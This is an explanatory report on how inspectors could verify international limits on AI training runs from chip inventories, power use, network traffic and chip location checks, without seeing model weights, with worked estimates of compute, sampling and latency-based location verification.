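# Verifying limits on AI from chip counts, power, network traffic and logs, without access to model weights

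## What a limit on AI asks inspectors to check

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) also call for verification, because a government that restrains its own AI companies will want evidence that a rival government is doing the same. The most direct evidence would be the rival's AI models, but their owners guard them closely. Researchers have therefore asked how much an outsider can learn from the number of chips at a site, the electricity the chips draw, the traffic between them and the logs they produce. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and makes statements about them. The verifier is the party that checks those statements, and may be an inspectorate, another state or an auditor.

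### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Today's AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. The chips pass a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its output and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, with a new batch each time. Inference is the use of the finished model to calculate answers, with the weights fixed. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computation than the original run.

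Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers. Because chip types differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread them over many chips. These chips have to exchange results at every step, so developers connect them into clusters with very fast links.

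*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, defines "large-scale" AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Work of that size is hard to hide completely, but finding the cluster doesn't show what it is doing, because most chips that run finished models (inference) can also train new ones. An operator may claim that its chips do only inference, and the verifier needs a way to test that claim. This problem takes up much of *Summary*, a plain-language account of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants states to halt or limit AI development.

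### Why the rules count operations

Ideally a rule would limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a limit applied after training comes too late to prevent the model from being made. In the draft treaty they published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a team at MIRI, would have preferred to limit capabilities but settled for computational resources as "an available proxy". A developer can estimate a training run's total FLOP from its plans before the run starts, and the most capable models have tended to be those trained with the most FLOP.

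Compute also has a physical form, unlike data and algorithms, which take up almost no space and copy easily. Electricity leaves a trace, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has too many other uses for anyone to account for all of it. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a handful of manufacturers make them.

Governments have set compute thresholds, numbers of FLOP above which developers take on legal duties. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US government. A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform that many operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties. Neither threshold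 caps the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites both laws among its reasons for studying limits on training compute, but grants that the size of a run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability.

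### An example agreement, and the real ones

As a running example, suppose two states agree that every operator on their territory must declare each training run above 10^26 FLOP and hand over a declared inventory, a list of all its AI chips with their types, serial numbers and locations. Runs above the threshold are legal if declared, and smaller runs and inference need no declaration. This agreement is much weaker than the MIRI draft.

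As of late November 2026, no known agreement between states limited or monitored AI training. The closest came from talks in September between Presidents Trump and Xi, when the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they include no enforcement or verification. In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and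 neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A limit on training looks even further off. In September, Trump rejected an industry proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable, as Hsiao reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). Washington does have export controls. Since mid-November, overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries have had to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This rule gives the US government some of the information a verifier would want, but it is unilateral, and China has no matching right to check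 American chips.

### The verifier's two questions

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking whether declared uses of AI chips are true and within the rules, and looking for large undeclared uses. A declaration can be false, or it can honestly describe something forbidden. Undeclared work can run on chips the verifier knows about or on hidden chips, which may be in a known data center or at a separate site. If the verifier could rule out all four possibilities, no large violation would be left, but in practice it can only judge how likely each one is.

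In the running example, most of the difficulty is in the second question. The agreement sets no ceiling, so an operator gains little by declaring a run and misstating its size. It gains more by training on listed chips without a declaration, or on chips it left off the inventory. The first question still applies to the listed chips, because a cheating operator will say they were doing "inference" when the verifier asks, and that gives the verifier a false declaration to test.

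An operator who wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If a verifier would catch a secret run 95 percent of the time on listed chips but 20 percent of the time at a hidden site (invented figures), the agreement's real detection rate is about 20 percent. An operator can also split a run so that each part stays under the limit. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, for example, it could do 6 × 10^25 on listed chips and another 6 × 10^25 on hidden ones, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting each check to catch anything above half the limit, which here is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

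### What "without the weights" means

An operator could answer most of the verifier's questions by handing everything over, but operators will not do that. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and the owner cannot trace or recall copies. Baker and colleagues insist on technology that keeps operators' declarations confidential, because their scheme has operators declare their weights, training data and code. They consider a list of chips much less sensitive, because a competitor can do little with it. A hostile state could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

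States also have secrets to protect. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness that would prove a state's compliance may make it less safe. The tradeoff is sharpest where armies and intelligence services use AI on the same kind of chips that the limit covers.

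Inspectors who check a limit without access to the weights use only evidence that doesn't reveal a model's weights, the data and code used to make it, or the numbers its chips exchange while they calculate. This evidence includes chip counts, purchase records, power readings, the volume and timing of network traffic, and telemetry (readings such as temperature and memory use that a chip reports about itself).

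In a second family of checks, the operator passes the weights to a sealed device that outputs only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". The device may be a small computing cluster whose security both sides have confirmed, or an AI chip with Confidential Computing, a hardware feature meant to ensure that only a program both sides have approved can read the encrypted data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the feature with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. These methods can show much more than a power meter can, but the operator has to trust the device to keep the weights secret, and Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

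Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers, and inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer both questions. The last column shows how the definition above applies to their list.

| Layer | What it gives the verifier | Works without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records by the chip of its own activity | Only for records of identity and usage, not of memory contents |
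| 2. Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Only if the tap measures volume and timing and ignores content |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, for comparison with what the declared work should need | Yes for the readings; no for re-running the declared work |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Yes |
| 5. Interviews with personnel | Inconsistencies between accounts | Yes |
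| 6. National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Yes, unless agents steal the weights |

The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready. How well they work depends on how many people it takes to commit a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues, who drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews, expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

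### From the first design to a draft treaty

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first full design for a system of this kind. Each AI chip would run tamper-evident firmware that, at random moments, copies the part of the weights in its memory and stores a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the weights. For each fingerprint, the operator would have to provide a transcript of the training run, including data, settings and intermediate weights. The operator and inspectors would then securely check that this run would have produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that operators could not hide any from inspectors. Confirming a fingerprint requires the real weights, so the design belongs with the sealed checks.

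Shavit also calculated that in a world with ten million H100s, inspectors would need to examine a random sample of about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, they would need about 77,000, since a smaller run uses fewer chips. The calculation assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. It covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first half of a run doesn't show that the operator went on to exceed the limit. Shavit left small runs and fine-tuning out of the system, and many chips already on the market in 2023 lacked the security features it needs. Nobody has built the system, but it remains the starting point for later work.

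Harack and colleagues judged that states could not immediately verify rules on computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort, and that a few years might be enough. One scheme they describe needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centers, and a separate data center that all sides have checked, to run confidential computations. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Their conclusion is an expert judgment that has not been tested in a trial. It also depends on sealed devices, so it doesn't show that power readings and chip counts alone would be enough.

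Scher and Thiergart put more weight on access. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras with existing technology if governments let them in.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is much stricter than the running example. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the example's limit and less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. For further training of existing models, the ban begins at 10^23. Operators must report any run above 10^22 beforehand and wait for approval. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training. The drafters count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or without adjustment, whichever gives the higher total, so that operators can't lower their total by switching to a less precise number format.

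The drafters define a cluster just as strictly, as any set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Every cluster has to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they share a location, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so the drafters expect a cheat who stays below the cluster limit to achieve little. States would register all clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

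Verification under the draft treaty can include access to the model weights. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the operator must give inspectors supervised access to its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and at the end.

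## Working out how large a training run a site could have done

To check a data center against a limit set in FLOP, a verifier has to work out how many FLOP its chips could have performed. The European Commission (2025) gives the formula C = N × L × H × U in its guidelines for developers on applying the AI Act's thresholds. C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the utilization, the share of that peak speed the chips reach on average.

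One of the Commission's worked cases is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). Multiplying this by the H100's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 50 percent gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the running example.

### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 10^20 FLOP per second. At full speed they would perform 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40 percent utilization, the same run would take about 29 days.

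Utilization of 40 percent is typical. *Estimation*, the methods page for an AI model database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts utilization in large training runs at around 30 to 50 percent. The run takes 23 to 39 days over that range.

Published estimates of this kind are worth recalculating. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what cloud companies could check about their customers, says that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, that many H100s at that utilization would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and would reach 10^26 in about 57.

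The largest known training run as of July 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The example site would need almost five months to do that much at 40 percent utilization. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The biggest sites are much bigger than the example. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in about a day at peak speed, or two and a half days at 40 percent utilization.

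### Peak or typical speed

A verifier estimating the likely size of a run should assume typical utilization. To find the largest run the site could have done, the verifier has to assume 100 percent, because an operator with better software could exceed any lower figure. This upper limit is two to three times what the site would achieve in practice.

A ceiling is useful for clearing small sites. About 3,200 H100s running at peak speed would take a full year to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a site with fewer chips can't have done the run alone within a year. The buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest lowers this threshold to about 1,600. For a larger site, the ceiling shows only that a violation was possible.

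The verifier also has to choose a time window, and one year may become too short. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times.

"Utilization" can also refer to power draw. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that chip utilization in training often approaches 80 percent, but this is a power engineering figure for how heavily the chips load the grid. A chip can draw most of its rated power while doing well under half of its peak FLOP. Using 80 percent in the formula instead of 40 doubles the estimated run.

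### Number formats and different chips

Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. Under that rule, an operator who trains entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10^26 FLOP at the example site in about six days at peak speed. To calculate an upper limit, a verifier therefore has to use the chip's speed in the fastest format that works for training.

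A rule could count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but then an operator could do twice as many 8-bit operations under the same limit, and would gain if each one contributed nearly as much to training as a 16-bit operation. The MIRI draft treaty closes both loopholes by using whichever count is higher. An agreement also has to settle how to count a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips perform as a single step. Epoch AI counts this as two FLOP, to match the way manufacturers usually quote chip speeds. If one side counted it as one and the other as two, their totals for the same run would differ by a factor of two.

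Few sites have only one type of chip. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their speed on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's older A100, which the Commission rates at 300 trillion FLOP per second, counts as 0.3. The V100, at 125 trillion, counts as 0.13. A site with 10,000 H100s, 10,000 A100s and 10,000 V100s therefore has 30,000 chips but only about 14,300 H100-equivalents.

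This conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, which often determine how much of its peak speed a chip reaches. The upper limit on a run's size still holds, since slow memory can't push a chip above its peak. But the omission does affect estimates of a run's likely size, because two sites with equal H100-equivalents may do very different amounts of useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for both memory and the links between chips.

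### Counting from the model's side

We can also estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. For most large language models, training takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. A token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word on average.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per weight needed to train on one token. To process the token, the chips use each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find how to adjust each weight takes about twice as many, another 4 FLOP. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion weights could train on about 17 trillion tokens before it reached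 10^26 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so P should include only the weights in use.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. A verifier without access to the weights can count the chips but must rely on the operator's claims for P and D. The formula is still useful as a cross-check. Suppose the operator of the example site declares a 29-day run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization the chips could have done five times as much, so the verifier can ask what the remaining capacity was used for. If the declared weights and tokens imply more computation than the ceiling, either the declaration is wrong or some of the training happened elsewhere.

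An honest operator's two figures won't match exactly. The Commission's count leaves out the repeated calculations that developers do to save memory, though the chips have to perform them, and tests of the model that don't improve it. It includes the compute a developer spends on generating private training data with another model, even data the developer throws away, but 6 × P × D omits this compute. The Commission asks developers for estimates that are, in their best judgement, within 30 percent. Outsiders' estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a 90 percent interval of a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones, such as the estimate for GPT-4, have an interval of a factor of about 31.

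### From chips to electricity

A verifier who can't count the chips may still be able to find out how much electricity the site uses. Epoch AI estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by two overheads. The first covers the rest of the server. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, which is 1.82 times the total for its chips, rated at 700 W each. The second is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole site's electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Most of the difference is cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page for chip clusters cites an average PUE of 1.14 for American AI data centers in 2023.

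Multiplying these gives 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1.45 kW per H100. At a rounded 1.5 kW, the 100,000-chip site draws about 150 MW, and the 29-day run uses about 100 GWh. Each FLOP takes about 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at peak speed and 3.8 at 40 percent utilization.

Measurements suggest that 1.5 kW is somewhat high. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, recorded the power of H100 servers at an American national laboratory ten times a second. A stress test drove the chips to 696 W, almost exactly their rated power, but ordinary AI work didn't keep whole servers near their rated power. Servers rated at 3.52 kW, with four H100s each, levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kW while serving a language model to as many users as they could handle. When the researchers used their measurements to simulate a 10 MW site doing training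 and fine-tuning, its computing equipment peaked at about 7.3 MW with every server busy.

These figures cover only the AI chips and main processors, not fans or network equipment. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which the eight-chip server drew at most 8.4 kW during training, 18 percent below its rating. With that figure and the same PUE, the example site would draw about 120 MW and use about 84 GWh over the 29 days.

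### From an electricity bill back to FLOP

Now suppose the verifier has only an electricity bill for 100 GWh. Dividing that energy by the power each H100-equivalent draws, including cooling, gives the number of chip-hours the electricity could have supplied. Each chip-hour provides 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at peak speed, so multiplying the chip-hours by that figure and by the utilization gives an estimate of the training compute.

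The power per H100-equivalent varies most. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, work out to 2.1 kW of computing-equipment power per H100-equivalent. For the world's stock of AI chips, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports over 15 million H100-equivalents that need over 10 GW, or roughly 0.7 kW each. This average is lower because many of the chips are newer and more efficient than the H100. The table assumes that the 0.7 kW figure excludes cooling.

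| Assumed site | Power per H100-equivalent before cooling | PUE | Utilization | FLOP from 100 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips like Horinger's, ordinary building | 2.1 kW | 1.43 | 30% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| H100s, typical AI data center | 1.3 kW | 1.14 | 40% | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| World average chips, very efficient building | 0.7 kW | 1.08 | 50% | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The same chips and building at peak speed | 0.7 kW | 1.08 | 100% | 4.7 × 10^26 |

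The PUE of 1.43 is the 2023 average for all American data centers, and 1.08 is Epoch AI's value for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. The same bill is therefore consistent with a run of about a third of the threshold and with one more than twice as large. The ceiling in the last row is close to the size of Grok 4, and training in 8-bit arithmetic would double that ceiling.

Knowing the chip type narrows the range more than anything else. Chip type accounts for a factor of three between the first and third rows, compared with 1.7 for utilization and 1.3 for cooling. The most efficient chips on the market do better than the world average, so a verifier who knows nothing about the hardware would need an even higher ceiling. Epoch AI expects chips' FLOP per second per watt to grow by about 26% a year, so the range should also shift over time.

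A verifier who knew the exact chip type and PUE still couldn't determine utilization from power alone, because a chip's power doesn't rise in proportion to its work. In the tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server's power levelled off at about 100 requests per second, but its output kept rising with more requests. Two servers with the same power draw could therefore have done quite different numbers of FLOP.

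### One run, several, or none

Heim and colleagues call the compute available to a customer over a period its "compute budget". The customer could use all of it for a single training run, divide it among several smaller runs or use it to run finished models. The budget is therefore an upper bound on the compute used for any one of these jobs, and the verifier can calculate it without knowing which job the chips did.

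In 29 days at 40 percent utilization, the example site could complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP or ten runs of 10^25, or it could do only inference. In this example, the operator would have to declare only the 10^26 run. Telling training from inference takes other evidence, such as the pattern of the site's power draw.

Ordinary AI companies do divide up their compute. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that they are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best way to train. Under the Commission's rules, an exploratory experiment doesn't count towards a model's compute total if the developer uses only the lessons from it. An honest developer's site will therefore often have used far more compute than its declared run needed, and a verifier who treated every surplus as a hidden run would raise many false alarms.

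A training run can also be larger than any one site could have done. An operator could rent 100,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies in turn, for ten days each, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. At 40 percent utilization, each company would see only about a third of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer who kept that many chips would reach the threshold within a month.

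## Checking the declared chip inventory

The calculations so far start from N, the number of chips at a site. In the running example, the verifier gets N from the operator, who has a reason to understate it if hiding a training run. Scher and Thiergart propose establishing where every AI chip is at one moment, either from operators' reports and inspections or by monitoring the plants that make the chips. Cameras or the chips themselves would then show whether any had left their recorded locations. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many buildings.

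### From the factory to the operator's list

The count starts with production records. An H100 package contains one processor die and five working stacks of fast memory. Chip plants make the dies, memory companies make the stacks, and a packaging plant joins them. These are usually separate companies, so the verifier can check their records against each other. A manufacturer that left 50,000 H100s out of its records would also have to account for 50,000 dies and 250,000 memory stacks. The easiest way to hide chips is to record working dies as failures, since some dies always fail their tests. Inspectors should therefore count the rejects or watch workers destroy them.

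A chip usually goes from the packaging plant to a server manufacturer, and often through a distributor, before it reaches the operator. At each handover, the seller and the buyer should have recorded the same serial numbers. The operator's list is the last record in the chain, and inspectors will work faster if it gives each chip's rack as well as its site.

The verifier can then draw up a balance for all the chips ever made. It starts with the production total and subtracts the chips on operators' lists, unsold stock, chips in transit, scrapped chips and sales to countries outside the agreement. Suppose manufacturers made 10 million chips, operators listed 9.6 million and the other categories came to 300,000. The remaining 100,000 would be enough to fill the example site, though they are only 1 percent of production. Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium, and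 they call the remainder "material unaccounted for".

An accurate sales record can still give the verifier the wrong location. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, reportedly turned up in Shanghai. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. The shipping records helped to trace the servers after someone had found them, but until then a verifier relying on those records would have placed the servers in Malaysia.

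### How many chips to check

Inspectors then have to go to the site and compare the list with the racks. Checking all 100,000 chips at the example site would take a long time, but a random sample can be enough. If a share p of the listed chips is missing or false, the probability that n random checks all find a genuine chip is about (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad entry, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, which takes 299 checks at p = 1 percent and 2,995 at p = 0.1 percent. When p is small, the number of checks needed is roughly 3/p.

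The number of checks depends on how many missing chips the verifier is willing to overlook, and hardly at all on the size of the list. A natural target is to detect 3,200 missing H100s, which could reach the threshold in a year. The last row of the table treats the world's 15 million H100-equivalents as H100s on a single list.

| List | Missing or false chips | Share of the list | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
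|---|---|---|---|
| Example site, 100,000 chips | 3,200 | 3.2% | 93 |
| Example site, 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| Example site, 100,000 chips | 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| World, 15 million chips | 3,200 | 0.02% | about 14,000 |

An operator that takes all 3,200 chips from one site is therefore easy to catch. If it takes a few from each of many sites, inspectors need far more checks, 14,000 in total, but an international inspectorate could still manage that.

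The arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, and at a real site they may not be. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, and a thief would probably take whole servers. Inspectors who open 38 servers and check all 304 chips inside have therefore made only 38 independent checks. If 1 percent of the servers are missing, they have a 32 percent chance of noticing. They should sample 300 servers instead, and they need to check only one chip in each. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad entry. If they spot a fake only half the time, they need twice as many checks.

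The verifier must draw the sample itself, after the operator hands over its list. Advance notice can also weaken an audit. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on an American bill about chip tracking, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, because operators who know the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. They could also bring in chips from another site to replace missing ones, so inspectors should visit an operator's sites on the same day.

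Sampling from the list can only uncover listed chips that are missing from the building. To find unlisted chips in the building, inspectors have to pick racks at random, read the serial numbers and look them up in the list. Neither check reveals chips at an address the operator never declared, which the verifier has to look for by other means.

### What a mismatch means

Honest operators' lists contain mistakes. Suppose half a percent of the entries at an honest site are wrong because a technician mistyped a serial number or swapped a server without updating the record. A sample of 300 entries would include at least one mismatch 78 percent of the time. A verifier who reported every mismatch as a violation would accuse most honest operators.

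If a chip does not match the declared inventory, inspectors should first re-read its label, search the neighbouring racks and ask for paperwork, such as a repair ticket or a delivery note for another site. They can then check the operator's explanation with a third party. If the operator says the chip went back to Nvidia for repair, for example, Nvidia should have a record of receiving it.

If some sampled chips remain unexplained, the inspectors can estimate how many are missing across the site. Three out of 300 gives an estimate of 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or 200 to 2,900 chips at the example site. The upper end is above the 1,600 or so chips that could perform half the permitted compute in a year, so the inspectors can't clear the site and need a larger sample or a full count.

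The verifier also has to estimate how much compute the missing chips might have performed. The cautious assumption is that they have been running at peak speed since someone last confirmed where they were. A thousand H100s missing for six months could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the threshold in the running example. The verifier would add this to any other compute that the operator can't explain.

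### Keeping the list up to date

The MIRI draft treaty's 90-day updates would be too infrequent for new chips in the running example. About 32,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so an operator could take delivery of that many just after one update and finish a run before the next. To prevent this, operators could add chips to the list on delivery, and the server manufacturer could send the verifier the same serial numbers when it ships the chips.

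Each move needs two entries, one when the chips leave and one when they arrive, and the verifier should ask about any chip that stays in transit for weeks. Chips reported as broken also need checking, because some may still work. If 5 percent of the chips at the example site failed each year (an invented figure), the operator would legitimately write off 5,000, which is more than a secret year-long run would need. A verifier should therefore keep such a chip on the list until the manufacturer confirms its return or an inspector sees it destroyed. A repaired chip that goes back on sale should reappear under its old serial number.

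### Confirming a location by travel time

Inspectors can't visit every site, so researchers have looked for ways to confirm a chip's location over the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favoured measuring how long the chip takes to reply. GPS is more precise, but it is easier to fake, and its signals don't get through data center walls.

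The method relies on a private key, a secret number stored in the chip that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The verifier's server, at a known location, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. The server then checks the signature and records the time. It uses a new random number for each test so that the operator can't replay an old answer. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, state or software.

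Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the request can't have come from more than 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which reduces the distance to 100 km. If an operator claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chips must be within 750 km of the server, or 500 km if the signal went by fibre. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and 37 by fibre.

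A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one, because the delay may come from distance or from a congested network. A reply that took 200 milliseconds over fibre could have come from anywhere on Earth. An operator can make its chips look farther away by delaying their replies, but not closer. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberate delay would make the area of possible locations so large that it could alert regulators.

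*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later guide with the same title as the IAPS paper, draws on interviews with seven academics and describes how to turn these times into a location. The servers know their own locations, so they first measure the delays between one another to estimate how far a signal travels for a given delay. Each server then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, which is the one least slowed by congestion. Each server's result defines a circle around that server, and the chip should be where the circles overlap.

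These circles are smaller than the ones the speed of light would give, but less certain. The proposed calibration sets each limit so that about 95 percent of the measured distances fall within it, which means a chip inside its permitted area will sometimes appear to be outside it. The guide therefore recommends repeating the test over hours or days and acting only on a consistent pattern. It cites one study that achieved a median error of less than 100 km in Europe with 80 servers, and another that came close to that in the United States with 450.

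An error of 100 km is usually small enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what export controls need. The running example needs more precision, because China's chips are legally in China, and an operator could move some from a declared data center in Shanghai to an undeclared one across the city without visibly changing the reply times. Even a server next door to the data center couldn't confirm that the chips are inside, because a reply that takes a tenth of a millisecond could still come from 15 km away. Inspectors would still need cameras and visits to confirm which building the chips are in.

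The test also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could install a copy in an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer promptly while the real chip worked in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The guide raises the related problem that most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves. The server's main processor handles it instead, so the design has to make sure that this processor only passes on signatures and can't produce them.

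In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences, which an attacker can't copy the way it can copy a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A verifier would need to see far larger tests before relying on it, because even a 0.1 percent error rate would produce 100 false results at the example site.

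*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared methods of locating chips and found that measuring reply times, backed up by physical inspections, was the most robust and feasible. CSET expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have had too little attention. It wants one body to know where each chip should be, even after a resale, and an independent third party to run the servers. Two rival states would need something similar, because neither would trust servers that the other controlled.

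The servers used to verify chip locations should not cost much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this job. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The company says the software can confirm the location, authenticity and working state of Nvidia's GPUs, such as the H100, and already covers more than 100,000 of them. That is less than 1 percent of the world's stock if they are all H100s, and a few percent at most if they are newer chips.

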